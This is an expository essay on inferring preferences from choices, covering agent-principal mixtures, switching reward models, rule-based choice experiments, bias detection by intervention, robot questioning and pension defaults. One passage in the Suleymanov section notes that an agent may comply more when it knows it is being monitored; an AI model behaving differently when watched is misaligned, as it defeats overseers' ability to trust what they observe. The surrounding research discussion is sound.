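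Suleymanov works through a case with four options, in which u is 1, 2, 4 and 5, v is 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and α is 0.75. The observer sets the first option's value at 1 in both utilities. The way the agent's odds shift across four menus gives a cubic equation for the value of the second option, with solutions 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. Two of these are the true values, and each possible pair implies a value of α:

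- 2 and 0.8 imply 0.75 or 0.25.
- 2 and 1.34 imply 0.41 or 0.59.
- 0.8 and 1.34 imply a value outside the range from 0 to 1, so the observer can discard them.

The third and fourth options give similar lists, and only 0.75 and 0.25 appear on all three. Once the observer knows α, they can work out that 2 belongs with 4 and 5, and that 0.8 belongs with 0.4 and 0.2. This matching fails if α is exactly one half.

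The observer now knows that the agent mixes two opposite rankings in the proportion three to one, but not whether it obeys its principal three quarters of the time or only one quarter. The observer can settle this by assuming that the agent mostly complies. An observer who has learned u in a laboratory can also settle it, provided the principal's preferences have not changed since. Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance inside and outside the laboratory, because an agent may comply more when it knows that someone is monitoring it.

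### Impulse and reflection

Suleymanov's model describes two parties. We can extend it to one person who sometimes acts on reflection and sometimes on impulse, but only with further assumptions.

Suppose the woman orders her own lunch from various menus, and an observer recovers two utilities from her orders, one favouring salad with a weight of three quarters and one favouring burgers with a weight of one quarter. She may want to eat salad and occasionally give in to a burger. Or she may be recovering from an illness, with a doctor who has told her to eat more, and want the burger on reflection but order salad out of habit. Both explanations predict the same orders, so, as with decision rules, a utility's large weight does not show that it expresses her values.

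If the woman had an assistant ordering for her, the observer could tell their preferences apart by asking her to order for herself. Here she plays both roles, so the observer would need some choices known to come from only one of her two sets of preferences, such as orders she places a day ahead. Treating those orders as the ones that express her values is a normative assumption.

Even so, the observer has narrowed the candidates to two reward functions, whereas in the impossibility theorem behaviour fits every reward function. If both rank one dish above another, a helper can act on that without knowing which is which. If they disagree, the helper can at least calculate how much the woman stands to lose under each.

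The extension also assumes that α is the same on every menu, which is doubtful for impulses. Seeing a burger on the menu may trigger the impulse to order one. If her chance of choosing on reflection fell from 0.5 to 0.31 whenever a burger was available, the odds of salad against soup in the original example would not change, and the observer would miss the sign that she is using two utilities.

### Enough rankings explain anything

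Two preferences can explain more behaviour than one, and an observer could allow still more. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, let a person use a different ranking for each menu and look for the smallest number of rankings that explains all her choices. With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough.

To prove this, they pick any option b that she does not choose from the full menu. For every other option, they construct a ranking with that option first and b second. If she chooses something other than b from a menu, the ranking with her choice on top explains it. If she chooses b, the menu must lack at least one option, because she does not choose b from the full menu. In a ranking that starts with a missing option, b is the highest-ranked option available, so that ranking explains her choice.

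Two rankings are therefore enough to explain the choices of the woman who chose between flats in a circle. Suppose she takes flat C when all three are available. She may sometimes rank the flats by quality (C, B, A) and sometimes by rent (A, B, C). But the proof gives a different pair, (B, A, C) and (C, A, B), which fits equally well. Two rankings can explain any choices among three flats, so the fact that either pair fits is no evidence that she has two preferences.

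Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of all possible choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain tends to zero. Finding that a few rankings explain someone's choices is therefore informative when there are many options. With twenty dishes, nineteen rankings can explain anyone's choices from every possible menu, so it would be remarkable if two were enough.

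The number of rankings is still a crude measure of how simple an explanation is. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows a very simple rule, but explaining her choices from a list of 64 wines takes six rankings. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a good explanation also has a simple account of when each ranking applies. For example, someone might act as morally as she can unless that would harm her own interests beyond some limit, and then do what is best for her. Explaining her behaviour takes two rankings and one condition for switching between them.

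Other economists have modelled each choice as combining a person's several utilities, instead of following one at a time. These models can also fit a wide range of behaviour. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* shows that, under one added assumption, generically at most five "reasons" are needed for every "mistake".

### Two rankings that take turns

The idea that a person switches between rankings is much easier to refute if there are only two rankings and how often each applies is fixed. Manzini and Mariotti (2016), in *Dual Random Utility Maximisation*, study a person who follows one ranking with a fixed probability and a second otherwise, always choosing the best option under the ranking that applies. Suleymanov describes their model as a limiting case of his own.

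Suppose the woman is reflective 70 per cent of the time and ranks salad first, soup second and the burger last. The rest of the time she is impulsive and reverses the order. She then chooses soup over salad 30 per cent of the time and soup over the burger 70 per cent of the time, but she never orders soup when all three are available, because both rankings place another dish above it.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that three conditions characterise such a person when the two probabilities differ:

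- Adding options to a menu never makes her more likely to choose an option that was already there.
- If she chooses an option equally often from two menus, she chooses it just as often when the menus are combined.
- If she chooses an option with different probabilities from two menus, both below 1, she never chooses it from the combined menu.

Her choices then determine both rankings. If the probabilities are equal, more than one pair of rankings may fit.

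A single order of soup from the full menu would violate the third condition, so real data will rarely satisfy it exactly. Manzini and Mariotti call the model an idealisation and expect choices to cluster around two options when the data roughly fit it. They suggest several interpretations, including a "cool" self and a "hot" self, a shopper who is sometimes in a hurry, and a household in which either partner may do the shopping. The choices can show which ranking applies more often, but not whether it belongs to the cool self.

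Some well-known patterns violate even the first condition. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than another makes people choose the better one more often. For example, a second burger stall selling the same burgers at a higher price might increase sales at the first. No fixed mixture of preferences can produce this effect, and neither can Suleymanov's model. The published version of Manzini and Mariotti's work, *Dual random utility maximisation* (2018), accommodates this effect and similar ones by letting the probabilities of the two states depend on the menu. The model then constrains only whether a person chooses an option always, sometimes or never, so a learner that estimated α from one menu could not use it on another.

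### A whole population of preferences

Random utility models allow any number of rankings, and economists usually apply them to populations. Each shopper draws a utility function from some distribution and buys the best basket she can afford. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, Kitamura and Stoye (2018) test whether any such distribution could explain what a population buys, without assuming a formula for utility or limiting how much people differ.

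In the example of apples and pears, with its two sets of prices, a consistent shopper may buy a basket on Monday that would have cost less than her budget on Tuesday, or one on Tuesday that would have cost less than her budget on Monday, but never both. If every shopper is consistent, the shares who do each add up to at most 100 per cent. If the shares are 70 and 50 per cent, no distribution of stable preferences can explain the data.

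With more budgets, Kitamura and Stoye divide each budget line into segments according to which of the other budgets could also cover the baskets there. They list every combination of segments, one from each budget line, that a consistent shopper could choose, and test whether the population's purchases are a weighted average of these combinations. The limit of 2 on the sum of the flat-hunter's three proportions follows from the same reasoning applied to pairs of options instead of budgets.

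They used the test on British household spending on up to five groups of goods. No distribution of preferences fitted the estimated demand exactly, but the misfit was small enough to be sampling error. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, Youmbi (2024) found evidence against random utility in the same survey. The data supported a looser model in which a person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

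Passing the test reveals little about any one shopper. If the two shares in the example were 40 per cent each, the population would pass even if the same 40 per cent of people made up both shares and were contradicting themselves. Like the pooled lottery choices, a survey of different people each year cannot show whether people differ from one another or each person keeps changing.

### Following the same people

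Repeated choices by the same people provide some of the missing information. In *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023) let each person draw a new utility function in every period, and the draws can be related across periods in any way. This model fits any choices a single person makes, because she can have a new preference for each one, but it does not fit every pattern of choices in a population, provided that the menus people face do not affect the preferences they draw.

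Suppose researchers randomly assign shoppers to Monday's or Tuesday's prices, and half of each group buys a basket that would have cost less at the other group's prices. These choices fit random utility, but only just. A consistent shopper would buy such a basket at one set of prices at most, so those who do it at Monday's prices and those who do it at Tuesday's must be different kinds of people, who together make up the whole population. The next week everyone faces the same prices, and half of each group buys wine, which also fits random utility. Now suppose the wine buyers in each group are exactly the people who bought such a basket the week before. Then both kinds of people buy wine, so everyone should have bought it, but only half did. The two weeks' records therefore don't fit random utility when combined, even though each week's records do on their own.

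Kashaev and colleagues applied their test to an online experiment in which 2,135 people chose between pairs of lotteries. No fixed utility function could explain the choices of 8 per cent of them. The test did not reject the model with changing utilities, and simulations suggested that the test would usually have detected a failure of the model. But the model no longer fitted when the researchers required every utility function to obey expected utility theory.

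A value learner can use these results to decide whether a changing preference could explain a person's choices. But if the person preferred one lottery last week and another today, the results don't determine which preference the learner should serve.

### Rewards that switch

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have developed their own methods for agents with several goals. Babes and colleagues (2011) sorted whole sequences of behaviour into groups, each with its own reward function. Later methods let the agent switch reward functions within a sequence. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) adds a small neural network that uses the agent's history to estimate which reward the agent is pursuing at each step.

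Their algorithm alternates between two tasks. Given its current guesses at the reward functions, it calculates the probability that the agent was pursuing reward k when it took action a in state s:

P(k) = f_k·π_k(a|s) / Σ f_j·π_j(a|s).

Here f_k is the network's estimate from the history, π_k(a|s) is the probability of the action for a noisily rational agent with reward k, and the sum runs over all rewards j. The method then refits each reward function, weighting each step by its computed probability, and updates the network. It repeats both tasks until the estimates settle.

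Sheng and colleagues applied this to recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a maze of 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. Water was available at one location, at most once every 90 seconds. With three reward functions, the algorithm found one that led the mouse to the water, one that led it back to the entrance and one that spread its visits around the maze. On recordings held back for testing, the algorithm gave the mouse's actual moves a typical probability of 52 per cent (an average log-likelihood of −0.65), compared with 48 per cent (−0.73) for an earlier switching method and 42 per cent (−0.87) for a single reward function.

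This is good evidence that one fixed reward is not enough, but weaker evidence that mice have exactly three goals. The fit on held-out recordings kept improving as the researchers added rewards and reached −0.52 with six. They chose three because the gains were shrinking, the task had two obvious goals, and the earlier method had also used three. They also penalised rapid switching, which helped produce long stretches of behaviour that a person could name.

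In a simulated test where the researchers knew the true goals, an agent headed for a target but became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. The switching method estimated the value of giving up more accurately than a method with a single reward, with an average error of 5.60 against 6.74. It was slightly less accurate for the original goal, at 2.40 against 2.06, so predicting behaviour better did not always mean recovering each goal better.

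Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied an earlier switching method to people. They collected 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in public goods games, where each player chooses how much money to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally, so contributions help the group but cost the person who makes them. The researchers fitted two reward functions, one cooperative and one selfish, because going from one to two improved the fit most.

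Many players kept to either cooperation or selfishness throughout. But Hausladen and colleagues classed 21.4 per cent of participants as "Switchers", who changed between the two in 39 to 48 per cent of rounds. Switchers made up 41 per cent of players in games of seven rounds, 34 per cent in games of ten, 10 per cent in games of twenty and none in games of thirty. They suggest that people try both approaches at first and settle on one if the game lasts long enough.

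They argue that this switching is a distinct way of making decisions and not noise, but their numbers do not rule out noise. Someone who tossed a coin each round to decide whether to contribute would also switch about half the time, and her choice in one round would not help predict her choice in the next, which is nearly true of the Switchers. The Switchers also responded only weakly to what others in their group contributed, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41 for other players. Earlier researchers had labelled players like these "confused". An assistant playing on behalf of such a person could treat her as having two sets of values or as not yet understanding the game, and it would need to help her differently in each case.

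## Asking people about their rules, and testing them by intervention

Nobody asked the Switchers in the public goods games what they were trying to do. An observer who only watches has to guess whether a person values her rule of thumb, uses it to save effort or follows it by mistake. Some researchers have let people choose their own rules or shown them where their choices conflict. Others have proposed changing the outcomes people get and seeing how they react.

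### Choosing how to choose

In *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, Halevy and Mayraz (2022) gave 324 people a budget to spend on shares in two, three or six companies. Each company was equally likely to win, and only shares in the winner paid out. As with the Berkeley accounts, participants had to weigh a higher average payoff against a safer one.

Each participant tried two methods, for ten problems each. With the first, she used sliders to set her purchases in each problem. With the second, she designed a rule that a computer applied to all ten problems. The rule set how many companies to invest in, or how much more than the cheapest a company could cost. It also set whether to buy equal numbers of shares or spend equal amounts, and whether to start with a few shares in every company as a safety net. She then chose one of the two methods for ten more problems.

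Of the participants, 67 per cent chose the rule. The sliders allowed almost any sensible purchase, while the rules allowed only a few kinds, so someone with a clear preference among portfolios would almost certainly have done better with the sliders. Halevy and Mayraz conclude that many people have no such preference, and adopt a rule because it is a reasonable way to act without a preference.

If they are right, the participant follows her rule because she prefers to choose that way, not because she tried to maximise something and failed. She had practised the alternative, could see what she would get by following her rule in each problem, and had money at stake. Economists usually accept a choice made under these conditions as evidence of a preference.

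This would also explain why a utility function fitted in one setting can fail in another. Halevy and Mayraz imagine an investor who buys equal numbers of shares when prices are close and only the cheapest shares when prices are far apart. A learner would infer from the first set of choices that she cannot tolerate any risk, and from the second that she is indifferent to it.

### How many of the rules fit a utility function

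Berkeley participant 307 switched between two rules at a fixed price ratio, and a utility function could reproduce the switch. With three companies, a rule that switches this way can violate GARP. For example, an investor with 450 to spend might buy equal numbers of shares in every company whose share price is at most twice the lowest.

| Problem | Prices | Shares she buys | Cost of her other purchase at these prices |
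|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6, 12, 14 | 25, 25, 0 | 436 |
| Second | 8, 9, 16 | 13.6 of each | 425 |

In each problem she could have afforded her other purchase with money left over, so no utility function fits both.

Few of the available rules conflict this badly. Halevy and Mayraz make a weaker claim, that 72 per cent of the people who chose a rule chose one with no *simple* utility function behind it. Their standard is strict, and only two rules meet it: putting everything into the cheapest company, which maximises the average payoff, and spending equally on all companies, which maximises the average logarithm of the payoff.

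Another 17.5 per cent bought equal numbers of shares in every company, as someone who cared only about the worst payoff would. Others added a safety net to one of the two simple rules, and utility functions can explain these rules too. An investor who buys b shares in every company and then splits the rest of her money equally maximises the average of log(x − b), where x is her number of shares in the winner. If we count all these rules, about 63 per cent of those chosen fit a fairly ordinary utility function. The other 37 per cent leave out some companies and are harder to explain this way. This count does not affect the finding that most people preferred to state a rule.

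### Did people just want less work?

People might choose a rule only to save effort, without valuing the rule itself. Halevy and Mayraz tested this in several ways, including by varying the number of companies. The ten slider problems took a median of 2 minutes 15 seconds with two companies and 3 minutes 5 seconds with six, while designing a rule took about a minute either way. If people wanted to save effort, more of them should have chosen the rule when there were six companies. The shares who chose it were 68 per cent with two companies, 64 per cent with three and 70 per cent with six.

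Some participants could use a rule for the last ten problems only if they designed a new one, and they chose to do so about as often as those who could reuse an old rule. Lower stakes made no detectable difference either. People who chose a rule did not rush through an optional survey at the end. They also rated both methods as easier to use than the other participants did, so they were probably not avoiding the sliders out of confusion.

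In these tests, the preference for rules did not grow with the effort saved. But a rule saved more than a minute in every condition, so a general dislike of repetitive work could still explain part of the result, and Halevy and Mayraz acknowledge that they cannot exclude every other motive. The share of people who preferred rules was much higher among online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (79 per cent) than in a laboratory in Melbourne (49 per cent). Halevy and Mayraz do not know why, though they suspect that the online workers found it easier to learn how to design a rule.

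Another result suggests that the rules described how people were already choosing. Participants were more likely to opt for a rule if their first rule agreed with their own slider choices. Agreement was measured by how little the efficiency index fell when the two sets of purchases were combined. But a person may prefer a rule without having seen the choices it produces, and the experiment did not point out conflicts to participants whose rules produced them.

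### Which choices people take back

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did point out such conflicts, in an experiment with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first judged rules in the abstract, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. Under transitivity, one of the experiment's six standard axioms of rational choice, anyone who chooses black over grey and grey over white should get black when the options are black and white. If a participant accepted a rule, a computer could use it to make a real-money choice for her, and if she rejected it, she would make that choice herself.

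On average, about 85 per cent of people accepted each axiom. Only about 10 per cent accepted its opposite, such as a rule that picks white over black for someone who chose black over grey and grey over white. So people were not agreeing to every rule they saw.

Next, participants chose from 33 menus of lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations of the axioms. Participants who had accepted an axiom violated it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers then showed each participant every conflict between an axiom she had accepted and her choices. She could change her choices, drop the axiom, do both or neither, and any of these decisions could determine her pay.

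| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the same menu gets the same choice | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing an option she did not choose changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: mixing both lotteries with a third changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
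| Dominance: a lottery with better chances throughout is better | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, people changed something else or remained inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as choices that people themselves regard as mistakes. If so, a value learner could ask a person which of her conflicting choices to discount, which it could not learn by watching her.

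Suppose the woman whose choices between flats form a circle accepts transitivity, and her friend shows her the circle. Reversing any one of the three choices would break it. If she takes back her choice of B over A, her ranking becomes A, C, B. If she takes back C over B, it becomes B, A, C, and if she takes back A over C, it becomes C, B, A. Each ranking puts a different flat first, so her friend needs to know which choice she takes back, and not only that she accepts transitivity, to know which flat to find.

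The experiment provides little evidence about circles like hers. According to the online appendix to *When Choices Are Mistakes*, 32 of the 41 conflicts with transitivity came from a series of choices between one gamble and various sure amounts. People switched back and forth between the gamble and the money, which looks more like carelessness than following a rule. The other nine conflicts were circles of three lotteries, and people changed their choices to fit the axiom in five of them.

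### Mistakes, or pressure to look consistent?

A person might change a choice because she sees that it was wrong, or because she is shown a contradiction and wants to look consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to limit the pressure to look consistent by using neutral wording and letting people leave conflicts unresolved. They also compared each axiom with its opposite. When people resolved a conflict between their lottery choices and an axiom, they changed the choices 79 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the opposites. A wish to look consistent would not explain this gap, because dropping the rule also removes the contradiction.

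For independence, however, the gap disappeared in a follow-up with 500 people online. They changed their choices to fit the axiom and to fit its opposite equally often, in 31 per cent of conflicts. Three times as many people had accepted independence as had accepted its opposite, so the axiom does appeal to people. But their revisions did not show whether the rule they had accepted was a sensible one. People who scored low on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit independence more often than they dropped it (36 per cent against 17 per cent), while high scorers did each about equally often.

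The instructions may also have influenced people. They included practice rules, with comments that participants probably would not want one rule and that many people would find another desirable. None of the practice rules appeared in the experiment, but people could have learned from the comments which kinds of rule the researchers thought sensible.

The design also has no baseline for how often people change their minds when nothing conflicts, because Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to avoid tiring participants. The rate might be substantial, since people who had accepted the consistency axiom still gave different answers to the same menu about 28 per cent of the time. The researchers had chosen those menus to be close calls, where changing their choice makes little difference to them. But some people cared about revising. In the appendix, 46 per cent would rather have had their revised choices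 count, for at least one axiom, than receive an extra dollar.

It is even harder to interpret a conflict that someone leaves alone. One menu offered these two lotteries:

| Lottery | Most likely payoff | Other payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| First | $9.75 (85%) | $9 (5%), $1.25 (10%) |
| Second | $9.75 (90%) | $1.50 (5%), $1.25 (5%) |

The second lottery stochastically dominates the first, yet 59 people who had accepted the dominance axiom chose the first. After seeing the conflict, only 20 of them changed their choice to fit the axiom, and 27 changed nothing. Those 27 are unlikely to have wanted the worse lottery. More likely, they did not follow the explanation or did not think a few cents were worth the trouble.

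So a learner should not assume that people value whatever they decline to correct. Of 37 people who showed the certainty effect after accepting the independence axiom, 21 left the conflict unresolved and 11 changed their choices to fit the axiom. The 21 may value certainty for its own sake, but nearly half of the people who chose the worse lottery in the dominance example did not correct their choice either.

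### A distortion that watching cannot find

People can take back a mistake only if they recognise it, and some biases distort the evidence they would need to do so. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a bandit problem, where a person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results.

Suppose a diner keeps choosing among four restaurants, which serve good meals 20, 50, 60 and 35 per cent of the time. She chooses by a method called Thompson sampling. Before each visit, she draws a guess about each restaurant at random from her current beliefs about it, goes to the one with the highest guess, and updates her beliefs after the meal. But her perception is distorted. A good meal seems good to her with probability u, and a bad meal seems good with probability v. If a restaurant's meals are good with probability μ,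 they seem good with probability

ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ).

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, the four restaurants seem good 27, 45, 51 and 36 per cent of the time. An unbiased diner in another town might have four restaurants that really are good that often. An observer sees where each diner eats but not how the meals turn out. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two diners' choices would follow exactly the same probabilities, however long the observer watches.

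The proof takes one visit at a time. Both diners start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to pick each restaurant. At either restaurant, the meal is equally likely to seem good to both. Their beliefs therefore change in the same way with the same probabilities, and the argument repeats for the next visit. In simulations with up to 800 choices, statistical classifiers identified the biased diner no better than chance.

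With these numbers the bias does little harm, because the best restaurant still seems best to her. But if good meals seemed good to her 30 per cent of the time and bad meals 80 per cent, she would tend to settle on the worst restaurant, and her choices would look exactly like those of an unbiased diner for whom it is the best.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any planner. Here, the observer knows exactly how the diner turns beliefs into choices and still fails, because what happened to her and how she perceived it remain hidden. An observer who also saw how the meals turned out could learn which diner was which. But that requires a standard for a good meal that does not depend on whether she enjoyed it, and such standards are much harder to find for dinner than for investments or medicines, where they are easy to find.

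### Forcing failures

Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, in which the distortion depends on what the person already believes. This diner registers every good meal. If she expects a share m of a restaurant's meals to be good, the probability that a bad one registers as bad is at most

C·(1 − m)^p,

where C is positive and p is greater than 1. The surer she is, the more readily she dismisses a bad meal, and each dismissed meal counts as another good one and makes her surer still. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, she may keep going back to an inferior restaurant for ever. In one simulation, a biased chooser had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one after 1,000 rounds.

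The same feedback can reveal her bias. Suppose the observer arranges for every meal at her favourite restaurant to be bad. She starts with beliefs equivalent to having had five good meals and one bad one, so she expects 5/6, or 83 per cent, of meals there to be good. After 16 bad meals, an unbiased diner with the same starting beliefs expects 5/22, or 23 per cent, to be good and will probably eat elsewhere. A diner who has counted all 16 as good expects 21/22, or 95 per cent, and will probably come back.

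By the theorem, if the diner starts out sure enough, a finite run of forced failures makes the two diners' next choices as different as the observer likes. In this example, the error rate is guaranteed to be at most 10 per cent after 260 failures, but in simulations 16 failures were enough to classify 95 per cent of diners correctly. A gentler version spoils a meal only when the diner picks the restaurant herself. It took 27 visits, but an unbiased diner had fewer than ten spoiled meals on average because she soon went elsewhere.

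Those figures come from a simulation with an extreme bias (C = 0.01 and p = 2), in which a bad meal at first registers as bad about three times in 10,000. The test still works when about 8 per cent of bad meals register as bad at first. At about 11 per cent, the forced version still works, but the gentler one does not reach the same accuracy within 600 visits. Biechy and colleagues tested no people, but they had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, play the user. When it was 83 per cent confident of success, it reported a failure as a success about 35 per cent of the time, whereas the simulated diner almost always does so.

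The observer also has to know how much experience the diner's confidence is based on. An unbiased diner who remembers 500 good meals and 100 bad ones also expects 83 per cent to be good, and after 16 more bad meals she still expects 81 per cent. She keeps coming back because she has good evidence, but the test would wrongly count her as biased.

Some fixed distortions stay hidden even under intervention. If a diner sometimes fails to notice a good meal but never mistakes a bad one for good (v = 0), she and her unbiased counterpart both see forced failures as bad, so their choices still match. Forced successes might make their choices differ, because she would miss some and her counterpart would not, but Biechy and colleagues do not analyse that test. If she sometimes mistakes a bad meal for good (v > 0), enough forced failures will make their choices differ, but the theorem does not give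 the number needed.

It is also unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching. Biechy and colleagues prove that watching alone cannot detect fixed distortions, and that a bounded number of forced failures can detect a strong confirmation bias. They do not prove both results for the same bias, so they have not yet shown that intervention is necessary where it is known to work.

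Even where such a test works, running it on people would be hard to justify. It gives bad outcomes to everyone, including people with no bias, and finding a bias doesn't correct it or make anyone better off. Biechy and colleagues expect that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and lose their trust. They argue that researchers should never fabricate outcomes, and should run tests only with consent, at low stakes and with counter-evidence that people can check. Consent creates another problem, because a diner who knows that someone may be spoiling her meals has a good reason to dismiss them as evidence.

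### Robots that ask about what they were not shown

Robotics researchers have tried a milder intervention, which directs a person's attention without changing her outcomes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone who guides a robot arm to show it how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

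Their model extends the softmax formula to the features of a path, such as the cup's tilt and its distance from the laptop:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β_i·θ_i·φ_i).

Here φ_i is the value of feature i along the path, θ_i is how much she cares about it, and β_i is how closely she attended to it. Only the product of β_i and θ_i affects what she does, so her demonstrations don't show whether she is indifferent to a feature or wasn't paying attention to it. This ambiguity was harmless when a single β applied to every feature, but with a separate β for each one, the robot can't tell whether it should keep away from the laptop.

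The software looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned rewards improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 with this method. They got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned before asking.

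Much of the benefit came from how the software interpreted the new demonstrations. Because the robot had named a feature, the software could assume that people were attending to it and give that part of their behaviour more weight. When the researchers used the same weights for all three kinds of request, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature did not noticeably reduce people's workload, and they did not prefer it to the other methods.

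The study could not test whether the method recognises real indifference, because the researchers told everyone beforehand that all four features mattered. The system also relies on a language model to leave out features that a typical person would not care about, so it could miss features that matter to an unusual person. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking people whether a feature matters to them.

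*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a later system in which the robot shows two possible movements and asks which is better. The system discards what the demonstrations suggested about neglected features and chooses questions that fill those gaps. In simulations, the learned reward after five questions was 13 per cent better on average than with a standard method, and up to 30.8 per cent better in one case. In a study with another 12 people, choosing questions this way and naming the uncertain feature each helped, and combining them helped more. People also found the questions easier to answer when the robot named the uncertain feature. Both techniques relied on a correct list of neglected features, which a robot would not have in practice.

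Directing people's attention to one feature can hide how they weigh it against others. Someone who thinks only about the laptop when she compares two movements shows what she wants for the laptop, but not how much tilt she would accept to protect it. When a single feature was uncertain in the simulations, focused answers improved the learned reward at first and then made it worse. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the others. Merker and colleagues propose widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not tested this with people.

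### What a question adds and what a test adds

Asking a person about her choices can show the learner how she views them. She can say that she prefers a rule, or take back one choice and keep another, and the learner can use her answer without a list of possible biases. But it must assume that she understands the question and is not just trying to please. Questions help little with a bias like the diner's, since someone who has dismissed her bad meals will sincerely report that the restaurant is good.

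An intervention can reveal a bias that the person does not know she has, because the observer controls the evidence and can see how she responds. But the observer must already have specific explanations that predict different responses. The result may show which process produced her choices, but deciding whether that process is a mistake still requires a normative assumption.

Asking and intervention can work together in the case of the flats. The woman may want low rent but overlook small differences in it, or she may want quality but be scared by large differences in rent. Her friend could remind her that 40 a month is 480 a year. If she has been overlooking small differences, she should now take A over B and B over C. The friend could also show her that she can easily afford the rent of 580. If fear has been putting her off, she should now take C over A. But if she switches to the cheaper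 flats after the reminder, she may have noticed a cost she cares about, or the larger number may have frightened her. Her friend would have to ask her which it was.

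## Pension defaults: what a person wants when presentation decides the choice

An employer who wants to know whether its staff want a workplace pension usually has far less to go on than a friend who can question the flat-hunter about her choice. It has one form per person, and many people never fill it in. What they get then depends on the default, the option that applies if a person does nothing. Under an opt-in rule they stay out of the pension, and under automatic enrolment they join it. Both rules offer the same two options, so a stable preference should lead to the same result under either.

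### One firm, two defaults

The default makes a large difference to how many employees have a pension. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees automatically in April 1998. The default contribution was 3 per cent of pay, but employees could change it or leave the pension. The firm added 50 cents to every dollar they paid in, on contributions of up to 6 per cent of pay. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, reanalysed data from the same firm, where 49.1 per cent of employees enrolled when they had to opt in and 85.9 per cent stayed enrolled when they had to opt out. In Britain, the share of eligible private-sector employees in a workplace pension rose from just over 40 per cent in 2012 to 89 per cent in 2024, according to *Automatic enrolment*,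 a report by the Institute for Fiscal Studies.

The long-run effect on savings is much smaller. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic rises in contributions, or both. Based on the first year alone, these policies would raise saving by 2.6 per cent of income, but the estimate fell to 0.6 per cent once the researchers accounted for what happened later. Employees who had not been automatically enrolled raised their contributions faster and partly caught up. Many people left before they were entitled to keep the employer's contributions, and leavers cashed out 42 per cent of their balances. Nine firms is a small sample, and the estimate assumes that leavers behave the same way in their next job. But *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025), which used data from more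 than 100 American plans, also found only modest average increases in saving after three years.

Late enrolment in opt-in pensions makes employees' early choices harder for a value learner to interpret. Suppose an employee ignores an opt-in form in her first year and joins the pension in her third. If she wanted a pension all along and put off the paperwork, her early choice was a mistake. But it reflected what she wanted if she was waiting until she was sure of keeping the employer's contributions, which took two years at the firm that Madrian and Shea studied.

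### Ranking only what her choices never contradict

Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) proposes a way to judge what is better for a person without deciding which of her choices were mistakes. It treats the default as an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect her choice but that a planner would consider irrelevant to her welfare. Under the paper's criterion, x is better than y for her only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

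| Employee | Opt-in rule | Automatic enrolment | Which option is better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enrols | In | In | Enrolling |
| Never enrols | Out | Out | Staying out |
| Follows the default | Out | In | Unranked |

An employee who follows the default enrols in the pension if enrolment is the default and stays out if it isn't, with the same two options available either way. Her choices therefore don't consistently show which option is better for her, though she may still prefer one.

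Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion never contradicts a choice that the analyst accepts as evidence, and that no other criterion with this property can rank a pair that theirs leaves unranked. Their criterion also cannot produce a cycle, provided that the evidence covers every finite menu. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x. A person offered all three would have to take one, and whichever she took, the criterion would rank another available option above it, contradicting her choice.

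This criterion gives a definite answer for the woman whose choices between flats form a circle. Suppose she takes C when all three are available. She never takes A when B is available, so B ranks above A, and she never takes B when C is available, so C ranks above B. A and C remain unranked, because she takes A when offered only those two but C from the full list. C is then the only flat with none ranked above it, so a helper who can offer all three should find her C. If she had taken A from the full list, the same reasoning would have led to A, so the answer depends on her choice from that list, which she may also have made by a rule of thumb.

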